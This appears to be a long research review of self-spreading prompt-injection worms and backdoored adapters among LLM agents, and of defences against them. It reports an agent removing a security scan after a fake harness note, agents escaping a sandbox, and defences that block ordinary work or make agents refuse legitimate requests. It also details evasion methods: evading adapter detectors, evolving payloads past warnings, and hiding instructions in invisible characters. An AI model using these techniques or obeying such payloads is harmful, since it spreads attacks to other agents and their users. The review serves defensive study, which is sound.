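Sun and colleagues did test whether adapters could be altered to evade PEFTGuard. Random changes to the weights never worked. The researchers then tested an attacker who could train a copy of the detector and use it to find small changes that would make an adapter look clean. They concluded that evasion considerably damages the adapter, but some of their results are less reassuring. With one setting, 65% of the altered adapters passed as clean. Averaged over all the altered adapters, accuracy on the ordinary task was unchanged at 97%, and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time.

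The weight statistics failed on the larger model for a different reason. Lelle found that, at that size, the random numbers that training starts from caused larger differences between adapters than the poisoned examples did. The behavioural test worked on the larger model without adjustment. It raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because the main comparison included only four clean adapters.

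A behavioural test also depends on choosing the right phrases, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of having come close to it. Lelle's trigger was a citation of a technical standard. The backdoor responded to almost any citation from the same series, but only 17% of the time to similar citations from other series. On a Llama model, the same training attached the backdoor to a different word in the trigger. With another trigger, one of the test's two measures failed completely.

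The test must also use the version of the model that will run. Operators often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and Li and colleagues found that an adapter can pass tests on the original model and then misbehave on the compressed one. Testing both versions detected the harmful adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected clean ones in 0% to 4%.

If doubts remain, an operator can try to remove a backdoor before installing the adapter. Sun and colleagues mixed in the original model's weights and retrained on clean data, which reduced one backdoor's success from 100% to 7% with little loss of accuracy. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjusting the direction of an adapter's changes in each layer suppressed five kinds of backdoor on three models and took under 20 seconds per patch.

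### Control over installation

An operator can reduce the risk, even without detecting any backdoors, by restricting which processes may load weights. Liu and colleagues point out that popular software for running models, such as vLLM, lets users swap adapters while the model is running. If an agent can use this function, a prompt injection could cause it to install an adapter, and an attack that arrived as text would then change the model itself.

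It is safer to give the agent no access to the loading function or the folder that holds the adapters. A separate process would load only files on an approved list, after checking each against the fingerprint of the version that passed testing. The agent could still request an adapter but not approve its own request. This would limit who can introduce an adapter, but it would not stop a backdoor that the tests had missed.

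### Adapters that spread themselves

Researchers have shown that harmful adapters work when people install them, and that one backdoor can end up in many useful adapters. To spread by itself, an adapter would also have to make its host agent publish the file or send it to other agents, and then get it loaded into the recipients' models. Each recipient would need a compatible base model and permission to load weights. Agents that use a commercial model over the internet generally could not load the file, because the weights stay on the provider's computers.

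If such an adapter existed, its host could pass on an exact copy of the file, so the content would not degrade the way a payload does when agents paraphrase it.

None of the 2026 studies of backdoored adapters demonstrates an adapter that spreads itself. Someone has to choose to install the adapters in these studies, and nothing in them causes the host to distribute copies. The payload in *AgentWorm* does spread itself, but it consists of text in configuration files and skill packages.

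*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest demonstration involving model weights, a computer worm that runs open-weight models on hijacked machines to work out how to attack the next machine. According to Matsuoka's summary, in 15 week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the worm spread through ordinary security flaws. The experiments show that malicious software can run a model on computers without their owners' permission, which a self-spreading adapter might also need to do. An attacker could add an adapter to the worm's model, but the worm would still do the spreading.

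## Can agents recognise self-propagating text when they read it?

A reader can learn almost nothing from an adapter's weights, but a self-propagating prompt has to make sense to the agents it infects. A filter or the agent itself therefore has a chance to recognise the prompt's purpose before it takes effect. This is difficult because a payload can take almost any wording, and ordinary messages also contain instructions, quotations and requests to pass something on.

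### Cleaning text before the agent reads it

Attackers can write instructions in characters that a screen does not display but a language model still reads, a trick known as ASCII smuggling. A harness can strip out these characters with almost no loss of legitimate content. This does not remove visible instructions, and many payloads need no disguise because nobody reads everything an agent reads. Even when a worm's payload is hidden, a person who checks an outgoing email can see anything else the worm adds to it, such as stolen data, as Cohen, Bitton and Nassi point out in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024).

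Delimiters mark outside content so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The payload stays in the context, however, and Lee and Tiwari's adjusted attacks got past such marks most of the time. Telling an agent where its messages come from can still make it more careful. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents at the start of each session that they had joined a network for talking to other agents, the agents trusted incoming messages less and infections fell substantially.

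A harness can also have a second model paraphrase outside text before the agent sees it. This should break payloads that depend on an exact string of characters, such as strings constructed to make a model repeat them as soon as they enter its context. But an accurate paraphrase will preserve any instruction written in plain English. Paraphrasing can also damage legitimate text, such as program code or contracts.

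*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a payload can spread while keeping little of its original wording. Three email agents formed a chain, and the first had a stored email asking it to do a small sum with the ticket number in each new message and to include the procedure in its reply. Every agent received a new ticket number, so a correct sum meant that it had followed the instruction rather than copied an answer. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 versions of the payload got both later agents to do the sum. In one of these chains, a copy detector scored the overlap in wording between the first agent's reply and the stored emails at 0.013 out of 1.

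A stricter approach lets agents exchange only fixed fields, such as a date or an order number. Cross recommends checking the structure of one agent's output before another agent reads it. Tightly restricted fields leave little room for an instruction, but they exclude the notes and summaries that make agents useful to each other.

Classifiers try to tell injections from harmless content without changing the text. Cohen and colleagues warn that detectors of known attack patterns can miss unfamiliar ones, and that using a full language model as the judge adds cost and delay to every message. In *AGENTANTIBODY*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller classifier, InjecGuard, on three benchmarks. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

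| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, InjecGuard | Tasks completed without an attack, no defense | Tasks completed without an attack, InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47% | 0% | 70% | 37% |
| AgentDyn | 59% | 4% | 53% | 16% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the classifier stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked much of the agents' normal work. It blocked more of this work on AgentDyn, probably because its tasks require agents to follow helpful instructions from third parties.

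The classifier made no useful difference on LatentBoundaryBench, which Weng and colleagues built themselves. Its attacks are requests that fit the user's task but cross a limit the user never stated, such as a request to send an internal report to someone outside the company. Nothing in their wording marks them as attacks, and the same is true of some self-propagating text. The email in OpenAI's simplest example asked for a reply in Spanish that quoted the whole message, and people make both requests for ordinary reasons.

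### Detecting the copying

That email contains little that a filter for harmful content would detect. But any payload that spreads as text, harmful or not, must reappear in the agent's output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build the Virtual Donkey, a guardrail for email assistants that compares the model's output with its input.

The guardrail runs after the assistant has drafted an email. It compares the draft with each email the model read while writing it, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts, METEOR also counts partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. The guardrail passes the highest score on each measure to a simple statistical classifier. If the classifier finds signs of a self-replicating prompt, the user gets an alert and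 decides whether to send the draft. The check is fast and uses little compute because it doesn't call a language model again.

The researchers trained and tested the guardrail using the archived mail of 100 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. An assistant answered 50 emails for each employee with ten stored emails in its context, and then answered them again with a worm in place of one of the ten. The researchers used 70% of the resulting 10,000 replies for training and 30% for testing. With the alert threshold set low enough to catch every worm, the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean emails.

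The guardrail also worked well on worms with other goals and on 20 other ways of getting the model to comply. It was less reliable on a different dataset, Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as Secretary of State. There, a randomly chosen worm scored higher than a randomly chosen clean reply between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the measures of overlap used. Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the guardrail, and they present it as a way to make attacks harder, not to prevent them. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), the version of the study published at a security conference, reviews guardrails in several layers of the system and the tradeoffs between them.

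Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a later public version of the guardrail, on the chains of email agents. At its standard threshold, it missed 8 of the 19 replies that got both later agents to follow the instruction. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

Most of the false alarms came from two kinds of task, quoting an email in full and reusing a template. The detector flagged every reply that correctly did either at the user's request, but only 2 of 48 paraphrases for each model and no ordinary acknowledgments of a meeting. Quoting and template reuse made up half the legitimate tasks in the test, so the overall false alarm rate would be lower in an office where people rarely ask for verbatim copies.

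Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Xiao chose a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms on a separate set of 192 legitimate replies from each model. But on new request templates, it still flagged 15 of GPT-6 Luna's 192 legitimate replies and caught only 1 of the 19 infectious ones.

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things as infection. Xiao found that the code behind the original data treated a reply as infected if it contained a fixed phrase from the payload. The detector therefore learned to find copied text, which only roughly predicts whether the next agent will obey it. Xiao's test is also limited, since it used a single harmless task and put every reply directly into the next agent's context.

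Even a perfect measure of copying would not show whether the copying was permitted. For example, company policy may allow an assistant to forward a list of contacts to one recipient but not to another, although the text is identical. Xiao built 64 pairs of such cases. Any fixed rule based only on the text gets exactly half of the cases right, whereas a check that consulted the policy got all of them right. Copy detection also has little text to compare when a payload travels as a link, as in some of AgentWorm's trials, because the agent has to repeat only the link.

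### Why most alarms are false

When infections are rare, a false positive rate of 1.5% can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages, of which 10 are infected, and the guardrail catches all 10. It also flags 1.5% of the 9,990 clean messages, which is about 150. The staff then have about 160 alerts to check, and only one in 16 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

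The same guardrail's alerts become more reliable as an outbreak grows. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages are infected, it raises 135 false alarms alongside 1,000 real ones, so nearly nine alerts in ten are correct. The alerts are least reliable early on, when the company would have the fewest agents to clean. Users who have dismissed 15 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

A language model may be too expensive to judge all 10,000 messages, but the company could use one to recheck the 160 that the guardrail flagged. If the model wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 20, seven or eight false alarms would remain. The model might also dismiss some real detections, and a payload might be written to influence its judgement.

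The calculation also assumes that the company's mail resembles the Enron test. If the detector performed as it did on GPT-6 Luna's replies in Xiao's experiment, it would catch about six of the 10 infected messages and raise roughly 3,600 false alarms.

### A warning in the agent's instructions

An agent can also recognise self-propagating text itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the end of the default SOUL.md, which is part of the agent's instructions. In it, they warned that some agents carry ideas or goals that try to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent. They used the paragraph as first generated, without refining it.

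The warning stopped all four action payloads from spreading, whereas agents without it were infected by the same payloads in about half of their meetings with infected agents. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to rewrite its SOUL.md and remove the payload.

The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning. For each of the four actions, a language model wrote candidates, the researchers tested them on warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and the model revised the best ones. The model had access to the full conversations, which included the warning and showed why each attempt had failed. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop.

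Most payloads could not infect even the first agent. A few agents carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on. The one payload that made a single hop did so about 5% of the time, and it used much subtler language about spreading. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a payload with that success rate would keep spreading only if each infected agent met more than 20 others and later agents were as infectious as the first.

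Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the result by what a payload needs to spread. All their successful payloads centred on explicit instructions to copy them. When the instructions were vaguer, agents soon stopped passing the payload on. The warning targets these explicit instructions, so an attacker who hides them to escape detection also makes the payload less infectious. The researchers think this currently gives defenders a strong advantage, and that slight changes to the warning would probably defeat payloads designed to evade it. A defender would still have to discover such a payload before knowing what to change.

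The researchers do not rule out a better attack, such as one that persuades the model to ignore its system prompt. They ran this test on only one model, and their method of breeding payloads tends to produce explicit instructions, the kind the warning describes. Some influences involve no instruction at all. The researchers cite an experiment in which seemingly harmless conversations containing specially chosen tokens shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals. An agent warned about requests to pass something on would find no such request in these conversations.

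Useful messages can also match the warning's description. For example, a security team may want every agent to install a fix and tell its colleagues to do the same. One warned agent in the experiment refused a request and apologised in case it had been a genuine test. Before relying on the warning, an operator would need to measure both how often it prevents infection and how often it causes agents to refuse legitimate requests.

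In these experiments, the warning was in SOUL.md, which the agent can edit, so a payload that got the agent to overwrite the file would remove the protection. Operators can avoid this by putting the warning in a part of the system prompt that the agent cannot change.

### Resistance acquired in training

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which deleted payloads from its own SOUL.md in the same study, resisted them without a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred payloads against it, but even those with harmless actions failed because the model rejected the self-replication itself. They conclude that Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it always had the warning in its system prompt.

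The experiments do not show which part of the model's training produced this resistance. The researchers also accept that a payload might get past it by leading the model to spread something without mentioning spreading. But trained resistance is in the model's weights, so a payload can't delete it by editing a file, as it could a line in SOUL.md. Every agent that runs on the model also has it from the start, whatever instructions its operator writes.

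OpenAI is training its models specifically against self-replicating injections. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, learns by playing against a varied group of defending models that train at the same time, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) says the company built the attacker because human testing could not keep up and common tests revealed little about its latest models, which already did very well on them.

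OpenAI added self-replication to the goals GPT-Red pursues in training after finding injections that copied themselves. OpenAI expects future models to be more robust because they will have encountered such attacks before, CBINEWS reports. One example they may encounter is a fake note about the harness summarising the session, which, according to Cross, led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script.

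The evidence so far concerns prompt injection in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red, failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. The benchmark does not measure spread, and the result dates from July, before OpenAI announced the new training goal. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested file-sharing workflows and found that 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, another model of the same generation, still stored the attacker's goal.

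Later, in Xiao's chains, GPT-6.1 Sol did not do the attacker's sum in any of its 216 replies, while GPT-6 Luna passed on a working payload in 26% of chains. But Sol had some reasoning enabled and Luna had none, so the difference may not be due to training.

OpenAI does not expect training to be enough. On a page about prompt injections, it calls teaching models to recognise them a hard, open problem. In its guidance on designing agents, it compares an agent to a customer support worker whom dishonest customers will sometimes mislead, and recommends limiting what the agent can do.

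### A memory of past attacks

AgentAntibody, developed by Weng and colleagues, learns from the attacks an agent meets, whereas warnings and training prepare an agent for attacks that somebody has anticipated. It keeps a record of past attacks and checks new arrivals against it, without retraining the agent's model. This resembles CRISPR, although the developers take their terms from human immunity.

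When outside text arrives, a language model picks out every passage that could affect the agent's behaviour, including harmless ones. It describes in general terms what each passage is meant to make the agent do, what persuasion it uses (a claim of authority, for instance), and how it relates to the user's current goal. The system then compares the description with a library of entries, which the developers call antibodies.

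Suppose an assistant once sent an internal report to an outsider because an email asked for it, and the user marked this as an attack. The resulting entry describes a routine-looking request for company material. It applies when the material is internal and the recipient is outside the company, unless the user has approved that recipient. A week later, a differently worded email asks for a budget.

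The system first searches brief summaries of the entries for likely candidates. It then scores how well the new passage fits a candidate under each heading, from 0 to 1, and calculates

C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 × G

Here G is the fraction of the entry's conditions that hold, or 0 if any exclusion applies. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 and both conditions hold, C is 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so the passage matches. If the recipient is a colleague, only one condition holds, so C falls to 0.45 and the assistant sends the budget. If the user has approved the outside recipient, an exclusion applies and C is 0.

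Each entry also contains a response to a match. The system may remove the passage, restrict one action, change the plan or ask the user to confirm. This lets the rest of the task continue. When the developers made the system abandon the whole task after every match, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 58% to 14% on AgentDojo and from 99% to 21% on LatentBoundaryBench.

The system updates the library after mistakes. If the user reports an attack that no entry matched, the system adds an entry. If an entry matched but failed to stop the attack, the system strengthens that entry, and if the alarm was false, it narrows the entry or adds an exclusion. Before saving a change, the system removes names, web addresses and other details from the description and checks the revised entry against the incident that prompted the change.

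The library differs from CRISPR mainly in that it stores a general description of an attack, while CRISPR stores an exact piece of the invader. When the developers tested a version that stored the attack's exact words, the attack success rate rose from 4% to 10% on AgentDojo, from 12% to 28% on AgentDyn and from 3% to 100% on LatentBoundaryBench. General descriptions also keep hostile text out of the library, although the model that writes the descriptions still has to read that text.

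AgentAntibody started with an empty library and let through 35.0% of the first five attacks, averaged over the three benchmarks. After 80 attacks, the cumulative rate had fallen to 6.1%, with only about 4% of the last 75 attacks succeeding. By then the library contained an average of 2.4 entries, and about 90% of encounters had reused an existing entry, so a few general patterns covered most of the attacks.

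The developers also tested what they call a vaccine, a set of entries that three volunteers wrote in advance without having seen the attacks. It lowered the cumulative rate after 80 attacks to 2.0%. On AgentDyn, however, agents running on GPT-4o-mini with the vaccine completed 43% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 53% when the library started empty.

AgentAntibody averaged 81% across the benchmarks and four models on a score that combines security with task completion, while the best competing defense averaged 37%. Much of that lead comes from LatentBoundaryBench, which requires a system to learn the user's unstated limits. The competing defenses had no way to do this. On AgentDojo, the lead was smaller, at 79% to 70%.

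All these tests were of prompt injection, and none measured whether an agent passed a payload to another agent. The attacks were a random sample from each benchmark and were not designed to evade the library. In principle, a single entry could cover many wordings of a self-propagating prompt by describing any passage that asks the agent to repeat it to others.

Learning from a first infection could also be harder when the payload spreads. AgentAntibody creates an entry only after a user notices a successful attack. A user would probably notice a missing file or a false payment, but might overlook a sentence that an assistant has added to a handoff document. By the time someone reports it, other agents may already have read the document. A company could then send the new entry to all its agents, but entries also reflect what one user allows, so entries about sharing or payments might not suit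 other users.

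## What do quarantine, memory isolation and cures achieve?

Filters and warnings work only if something recognises the payload. A harness can also limit an infected agent's actions, even if nobody has noticed the infection. Most such barriers are meant to stop the payload from lasting or from reaching other agents. They do little to prevent exposure or adoption, so an agent will still sometimes believe what it reads.

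### Sandboxes and locked instruction files

A sandbox is a sealed environment in which an agent's tools run. OpenClaw's version is a container with its own file system. An agent in the sandbox can still edit its instruction file, but the edits don't persist, because the harness discards the container when the session ends and the next session starts from the original file.

AgentWorm tested OpenClaw's sandbox and a milder setting that blocks most shell commands on four of its models. The table shows how often each step of the attack succeeded.

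| Setting | Payload stored | Harmful part ran after a restart | Payload passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands prevented the damage but barely affected the spread, because the agent edits its configuration file with a separate tool that the restriction does not cover. The agents became asymptomatic carriers, which could pass the code on without being damaged by it. The developers' overall success rate requires all three steps, so by that measure the restriction would have looked as good as the sandbox.

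The sandbox's zeros occurred because changes to the file never reached the host machine, however susceptible the model was. But this protects only against payloads that need a stored file. The email that got OpenAI's agent to quote it in a Spanish reply didn't need one, and a sandboxed agent could have sent the same reply. Agents can also escape a sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they reached Hugging Face's systems. The developers found no public OpenClaw configuration with the sandbox switched on.

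A narrower measure is to make only the instruction files read-only for the agent, so that only the operator can change them. This works better than a written rule because a file permission holds whichever text the model follows. The developers tested the strictest rules they could find in public templates, which forbade agents from ever changing their own files in response to a message, a web page or a skill package. The attack still succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 65% without the rules. In most of the failures they inspected, the model had read the rule and the payload in the same file, given them equal authority, and followed the payload because its steps were more concrete.

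If the instruction file is locked, a payload may end up in another file instead, where evidence from Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests it would spread less. In their chains, 88% of the agents infected by action payloads had the payload in SOUL.md, and they infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The other 12% had it only in other files and succeeded in 17% of attempts. Most of the difference came from the infected agents' own behaviour, as those with the payload only in other files failed to pass it on in 68% of attempts, compared with 23% for those with it in SOUL.md. An agent that starts with an empty context always sees SOUL.md but may overlook or dismiss a payload stored elsewhere.

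By the researchers' rule of thumb, a payload that succeeds 17% of the time keeps spreading only if each infected agent meets about six others, rather than two. The agents themselves chose where to store the payload, so this was not a controlled test of read-only files. An attacker who expected SOUL.md to be locked would also breed payloads for other files.

### Screening and separating memories

An assistant must write to memory to learn its user's preferences, so many operators will want to check new memories instead of banning them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested such a check with a small off-the-shelf classifier, which read an assistant's list of memories and answered a yes-or-no question about it.

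The researchers first asked the classifier whether the list showed signs of prompt injection, such as instructions aimed at the agent. It flagged all 104 infected lists and none of 104 ordinary ones, which contained facts such as how the user travels to work. But it also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as confirming the total before placing an order. They then asked instead whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier still flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but only 4 of the 24 lists with legitimate instructions. The remaining errors involved rules such as archiving chat logs every week, which resemble an order to send files somewhere.

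The first version also caught all 12 lists in which another model had paraphrased the payload's instructions, so it did not depend on exact wording. It missed four of five lists that contained the attacker's false belief but no instructions. Such screening can therefore stop an assistant from spreading a payload but leave it with a false belief about its user. The researchers did not search for payloads that could get past the classifier, so its perfect score may not hold against attackers who know about it.

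Another option is to give the assistant a separate memory for each task. In the file-sharing workflows, a payload usually had to last from a reading task to a later, unrelated writing task. Infected assistants still had both the goal and the instruction to spread it at practically every check up to 15 time steps later. With separate memories, the assistant would start the second task without the payload. The study did not test this. Separate memories would not help with a task that involves both reading and writing, such as summarising a report, and the assistant would lose useful knowledge from earlier tasks.

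Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied harmful goals that come from an agent and not from an outsider. They found that auditing or removing memory reduced the carry-over of these goals between sessions but did not end it.

### Stopping a payload from re-entering

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe a defense based on the order of events. They studied three unnamed open-source harnesses and found 31 files or stores that an agent could write to and that later entered its context. The most useful to an attacker were task lists that the harness reads on a schedule. Once a task list contained a payload, the next scheduled reading could make the agent post it to a shared channel without human action. Their payload travelled three hops on each harness and crossed from one harness to another.

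The first defense tested was removing permissions on one of the harnesses. An agent that could not send messages still stored the payload, and one that could not write files still spread it. Removing both permissions stopped both steps, but the agent could then no longer do its normal work.

A worm of this kind needs three events in sequence. Outside content influences something the agent writes to a file, the file later enters the agent's context, and the agent then takes a risky action, such as sending a message or changing its settings. Each event is harmless on its own. Zha and Wang's defense breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of file:

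- The agent can never change the files that define its identity and rules. Only the operator can, through a separate signed update.
- The agent can write to ordinary files, but the harness labels a file as tainted if outside content influenced it. An agent with full permissions cannot then read that file into its context. Programs such as format checkers can still process it, provided they return only a short result.
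- New memories go into a waiting area that the agent does not load automatically. The harness moves one into trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from an allowed source, carries little authority and has an expiry date. A preferred meeting time could pass, but an instruction to add a paragraph to every document would not fit the format.
- After the agent reads an email or web page, it loses its riskier permissions until the harness resets its context or an outside check clears the content. It can still summarise or classify what it has read.

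The first three rules protect only against content that comes back through a file. The fourth is necessary because a message from another agent can be hostile the first time it arrives.

Zha and Wang prove that no outside content can complete the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof considers two cases. If the content returns through a file, the harness refuses to load it. If it arrives directly from outside, the harness blocks the risky action that would follow. The result follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and the hard part is building a harness that meets them. The harness must control every such reading and action and start from a clean state, labels must survive between sessions, and the model must be unable to clear a label itself.

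They tested the defense on one of the three harnesses. The defense blocked every attack they demonstrated, and the agents still handled ordinary requests. They published no success rates or count of legitimate actions the defense refused. That count could be high for an email assistant, since almost everything it does involves reading a stranger's message and then sending one. The rules allow the user to approve a blocked action, but a user who has to approve every reply may stop reading them.

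### Cutting connections and suspending agents

Limits on outbound connections mainly affect onward copying. In the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 96–100% of infected assistants sent at least one document to the service that restored the payload, so the attacker also received much of their work. OpenClaw lets an agent contact any public address by default. Allowing only approved addresses would have blocked the service, and so would asking the user before sending a file to a new destination.

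The payload would then depend on the assistants themselves to copy it. When the attack ran without the service, fewer chains started, but those that did had a 73% chance of continuing at each hop, after the researchers corrected for runs that ended too early. Connection limits therefore keep documents away from the attacker and make outbreaks rarer, but they cannot stop text from spreading in files that people share anyway.

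Suspending a suspect agent also keeps it from spreading the code further, much as abortive infection protects a bacterium's neighbours. The sooner the agent is suspended, the more this helps. In the largest simulations, an infected assistant typically took 10 time steps to infect another. Much of that time passed before the assistant wrote the file that spread the infection. The file then typically infected a reader within three steps. An operator who suspends an agent therefore also needs to hold back the files it has recently written.

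### Why a memory reset does not end an outbreak

Restoring an infected agent from a clean copy cures it but leaves it as vulnerable as before. In a projection by AgentWorm's developers, cleaning half of the infected agents in every round, instead of 5%, still left between 37% and 58% of the population infected, depending on the model. The infection died out only when they also reduced contacts from five per round to one. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the payload would reinfect the network.

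Shared files make this harder still. Suppose an operator resets Bob's assistant, but one in ten of the files it reads still contains the payload, and it adopts the payload from seven in ten of those. Each file it reads then has a 7% chance of reinfecting it, which adds up to a 52% chance after ten files. Resetting every assistant at once would not change this figure, because the files would still contain the payload.

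*Share-Borne AI Virus* did not reset its assistants, but two of its large runs show how infected files sustain an outbreak. In one, the infections descended from one file stopped for 23 time steps, then resumed in five more assistants because infected documents were still in circulation. In the other, the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the payload, but its immunity did not remove the file from the workflow, and three other assistants that read it became infected. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

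A clean-up would therefore have to begin with the files. The operator could stop agents from opening suspect documents, remove the payload from those documents, reset the agents and only then allow sharing again. A lineage record would show which documents an infected agent had influenced. Without one, the operator could start with the most widely read documents, which cause a disproportionate share of infections. Deleting infected files would often be unacceptable because they also contain people's work.

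### Agent Smith and the Cowpox cure

If operators cannot reach every agent and file, they might release a cure that spreads by the same route as the infection. The most developed example is Cowpox (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It is designed to counter Agent Smith (Xiangming Gu and colleagues, 2024), an attack that spreads through images instead of text.

Each agent in this system can interpret pictures and has an album of images and a record of its recent conversations. In every round, the system randomly divides the agents into questioners and responders, then pairs them up. A questioner uses a retrieval program to choose the image from its album that best fits its recent conversations. It sends its partner the image and a question about it. The partner answers and keeps the image.

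The attacker starts with one agent and puts an image in its album, altered too slightly for a person to notice. The retrieval program scores this image far above the others, so any agent that has it keeps choosing it and doesn't have to be persuaded to pass it on. A model that looks at the image produces the harmful text the attacker wanted. That text enters the conversation record, which makes the retrieval program even more likely to select the image.

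Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation for r, the share of agents that are infected:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

Here β is the probability that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term is the rate of new infections. It contains r(1 − r) because an infected agent has to meet an uninfected one, and it is divided by 2 because only questioners send images. The second term is the rate of recovery.

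The infection persists if β is more than twice γ, and the share of infected agents, r, then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, 75% of agents end up infected, and a defender would have to raise γ above 0.4 to end the outbreak without changing β. If β is 1 and agents never recover, the number of infected agents would at first grow by half every round, so one infected agent would lead to about 1,000 after 17 rounds.

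Cowpox is designed to both lower β and raise γ. Wu and colleagues assume that the defender controls only a few agents and cannot change the others. The defender's agents converse as usual, but a language model checks their answers for harmful content. When it finds any, the agent makes a cure from the image responsible, in one of two ways.

The first method is to alter the hostile image further until the retrieval program scores it even higher. This usually removed the image's harmful effect as well, although the researchers had expected to need a separate step for that. The second method is to start with a harmless image and alter it until it outscores the hostile one, while keeping it matched to its own description. This suits cases where the hostile image contains nothing worth keeping.

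The agent then replaces the hostile image in its album with the cure. Since the cure has a higher score, the agent sends it to its partners, whose retrieval programs also select it over the hostile image. The cure stops infected agents from producing harmful text and protects uninfected agents before they encounter the infection. Both then pass the cure to others. An agent stays protected until the cure drops out of its album.

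To describe two spreading images, Wu and colleagues replace the original equation with a model in which each agent is unprotected, infected or cured. The hostile image and the cure can each convert unprotected agents and agents that carry the other image. The probability that a cured questioner converts an infected partner is ε, and the probability that an infected questioner converts a cured partner is η. The researchers prove that the infected share eventually falls to zero if ε is greater than η.

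Suppose ε is 0.6 and η is 0.4, and a cured agent meets an infected one 100 times. The cured agent is the questioner in about 50 of these meetings and converts its partner in 30. The infected agent is the questioner in the other 50 and converts its partner in 20, so the cure gains ten agents overall. The proof assumes that agents never forget either image, so eventually no unprotected agents remain and only meetings between cured and infected agents affect the outcome. The condition is met if the cure scores higher on average than the hostile image, which the defender designs it to do.

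Wu and colleagues report that Cowpox worked in their experiments and resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. Each experiment lasted 64 rounds, and every agent used the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers note that sharing one model makes the attack more effective. It probably helps the cure too, since an image designed for one retrieval program may not score well in another.

The proof covers only the eventual outcome, not the harm done before it. The hostile image spreads freely until it reaches one of the defender's agents. If one agent in 50 has Cowpox, about 50 infections will occur on average first. The method also requires a payload that spreads by scoring highest when an agent retrieves stored items. Morris II did spread through retrieval, since it relied on email assistants looking up old messages, but an agent that writes a payload into its own instructions does not select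 it by score.

### Vaccines and agents that cure each other

For payloads that spread by persuasion, the equivalent of Cowpox would be a cure that also works by persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something like this when agents with a warning in their SOUL.md talked infected agents into removing the payload. Their paper gives no cure rate, but it reproduces what one agent wrote in its SOUL.md afterwards. The agent recorded that another agent had found a self-replicating protocol in the file, and listed the protocol's tricks, such as claiming to be standard procedure. It then told itself not to follow instructions in the file blindly, to assume its own files could be compromised, and to consult other agents when unsure.

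That advice is sensible, but it has drawbacks. An agent that distrusts its instruction file may ignore its operator's legitimate rules, and one that consults other agents may consult an infected one. The cure worked because the agent was willing to rewrite its SOUL.md when another agent suggested it. The same weakness let the payload in, so a read-only SOUL.md would have prevented both the infection and the cure.

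Agents can also be vaccinated with false memories of having received malicious instructions and handled them safely. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Pierre Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues simulated a small team of agents running a chemical facility, where an attacker controlled one agent and malicious instructions spread from it to the others. They tested two versions of this vaccine and two of a general safety instruction. All four reduced the spread of the malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but they tended to make the agents cooperate less well.

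These vaccines do not spread. The researchers placed them in each agent's memory, so an operator could use them only on agents it controls, but could also withdraw them later. The same is true of the entries volunteers wrote for AgentAntibody.

### The risks of a cure that spreads itself

A self-spreading cure reaches agents that no single operator controls, which makes its mistakes hard to correct. If Cowpox's inspecting model wrongly flags a harmless image, the defender's agent will produce a high-scoring replacement and send it out. The replacement may do little harm, but it will displace other images in the albums of agents whose owners never asked for it, and the defender cannot recall it. A text cure could also change as agents reworded it, so an instruction to delete a particular paragraph might become an instruction to delete anything similar.

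Attackers could exploit cures as they could exploit warnings between agents, by presenting a payload as a cure or by altering a real cure and sending it on. Signatures would help if every agent knew whose cures to trust, but an attacker who stole a trusted signer's key could then send all of them payloads they would accept as cures.

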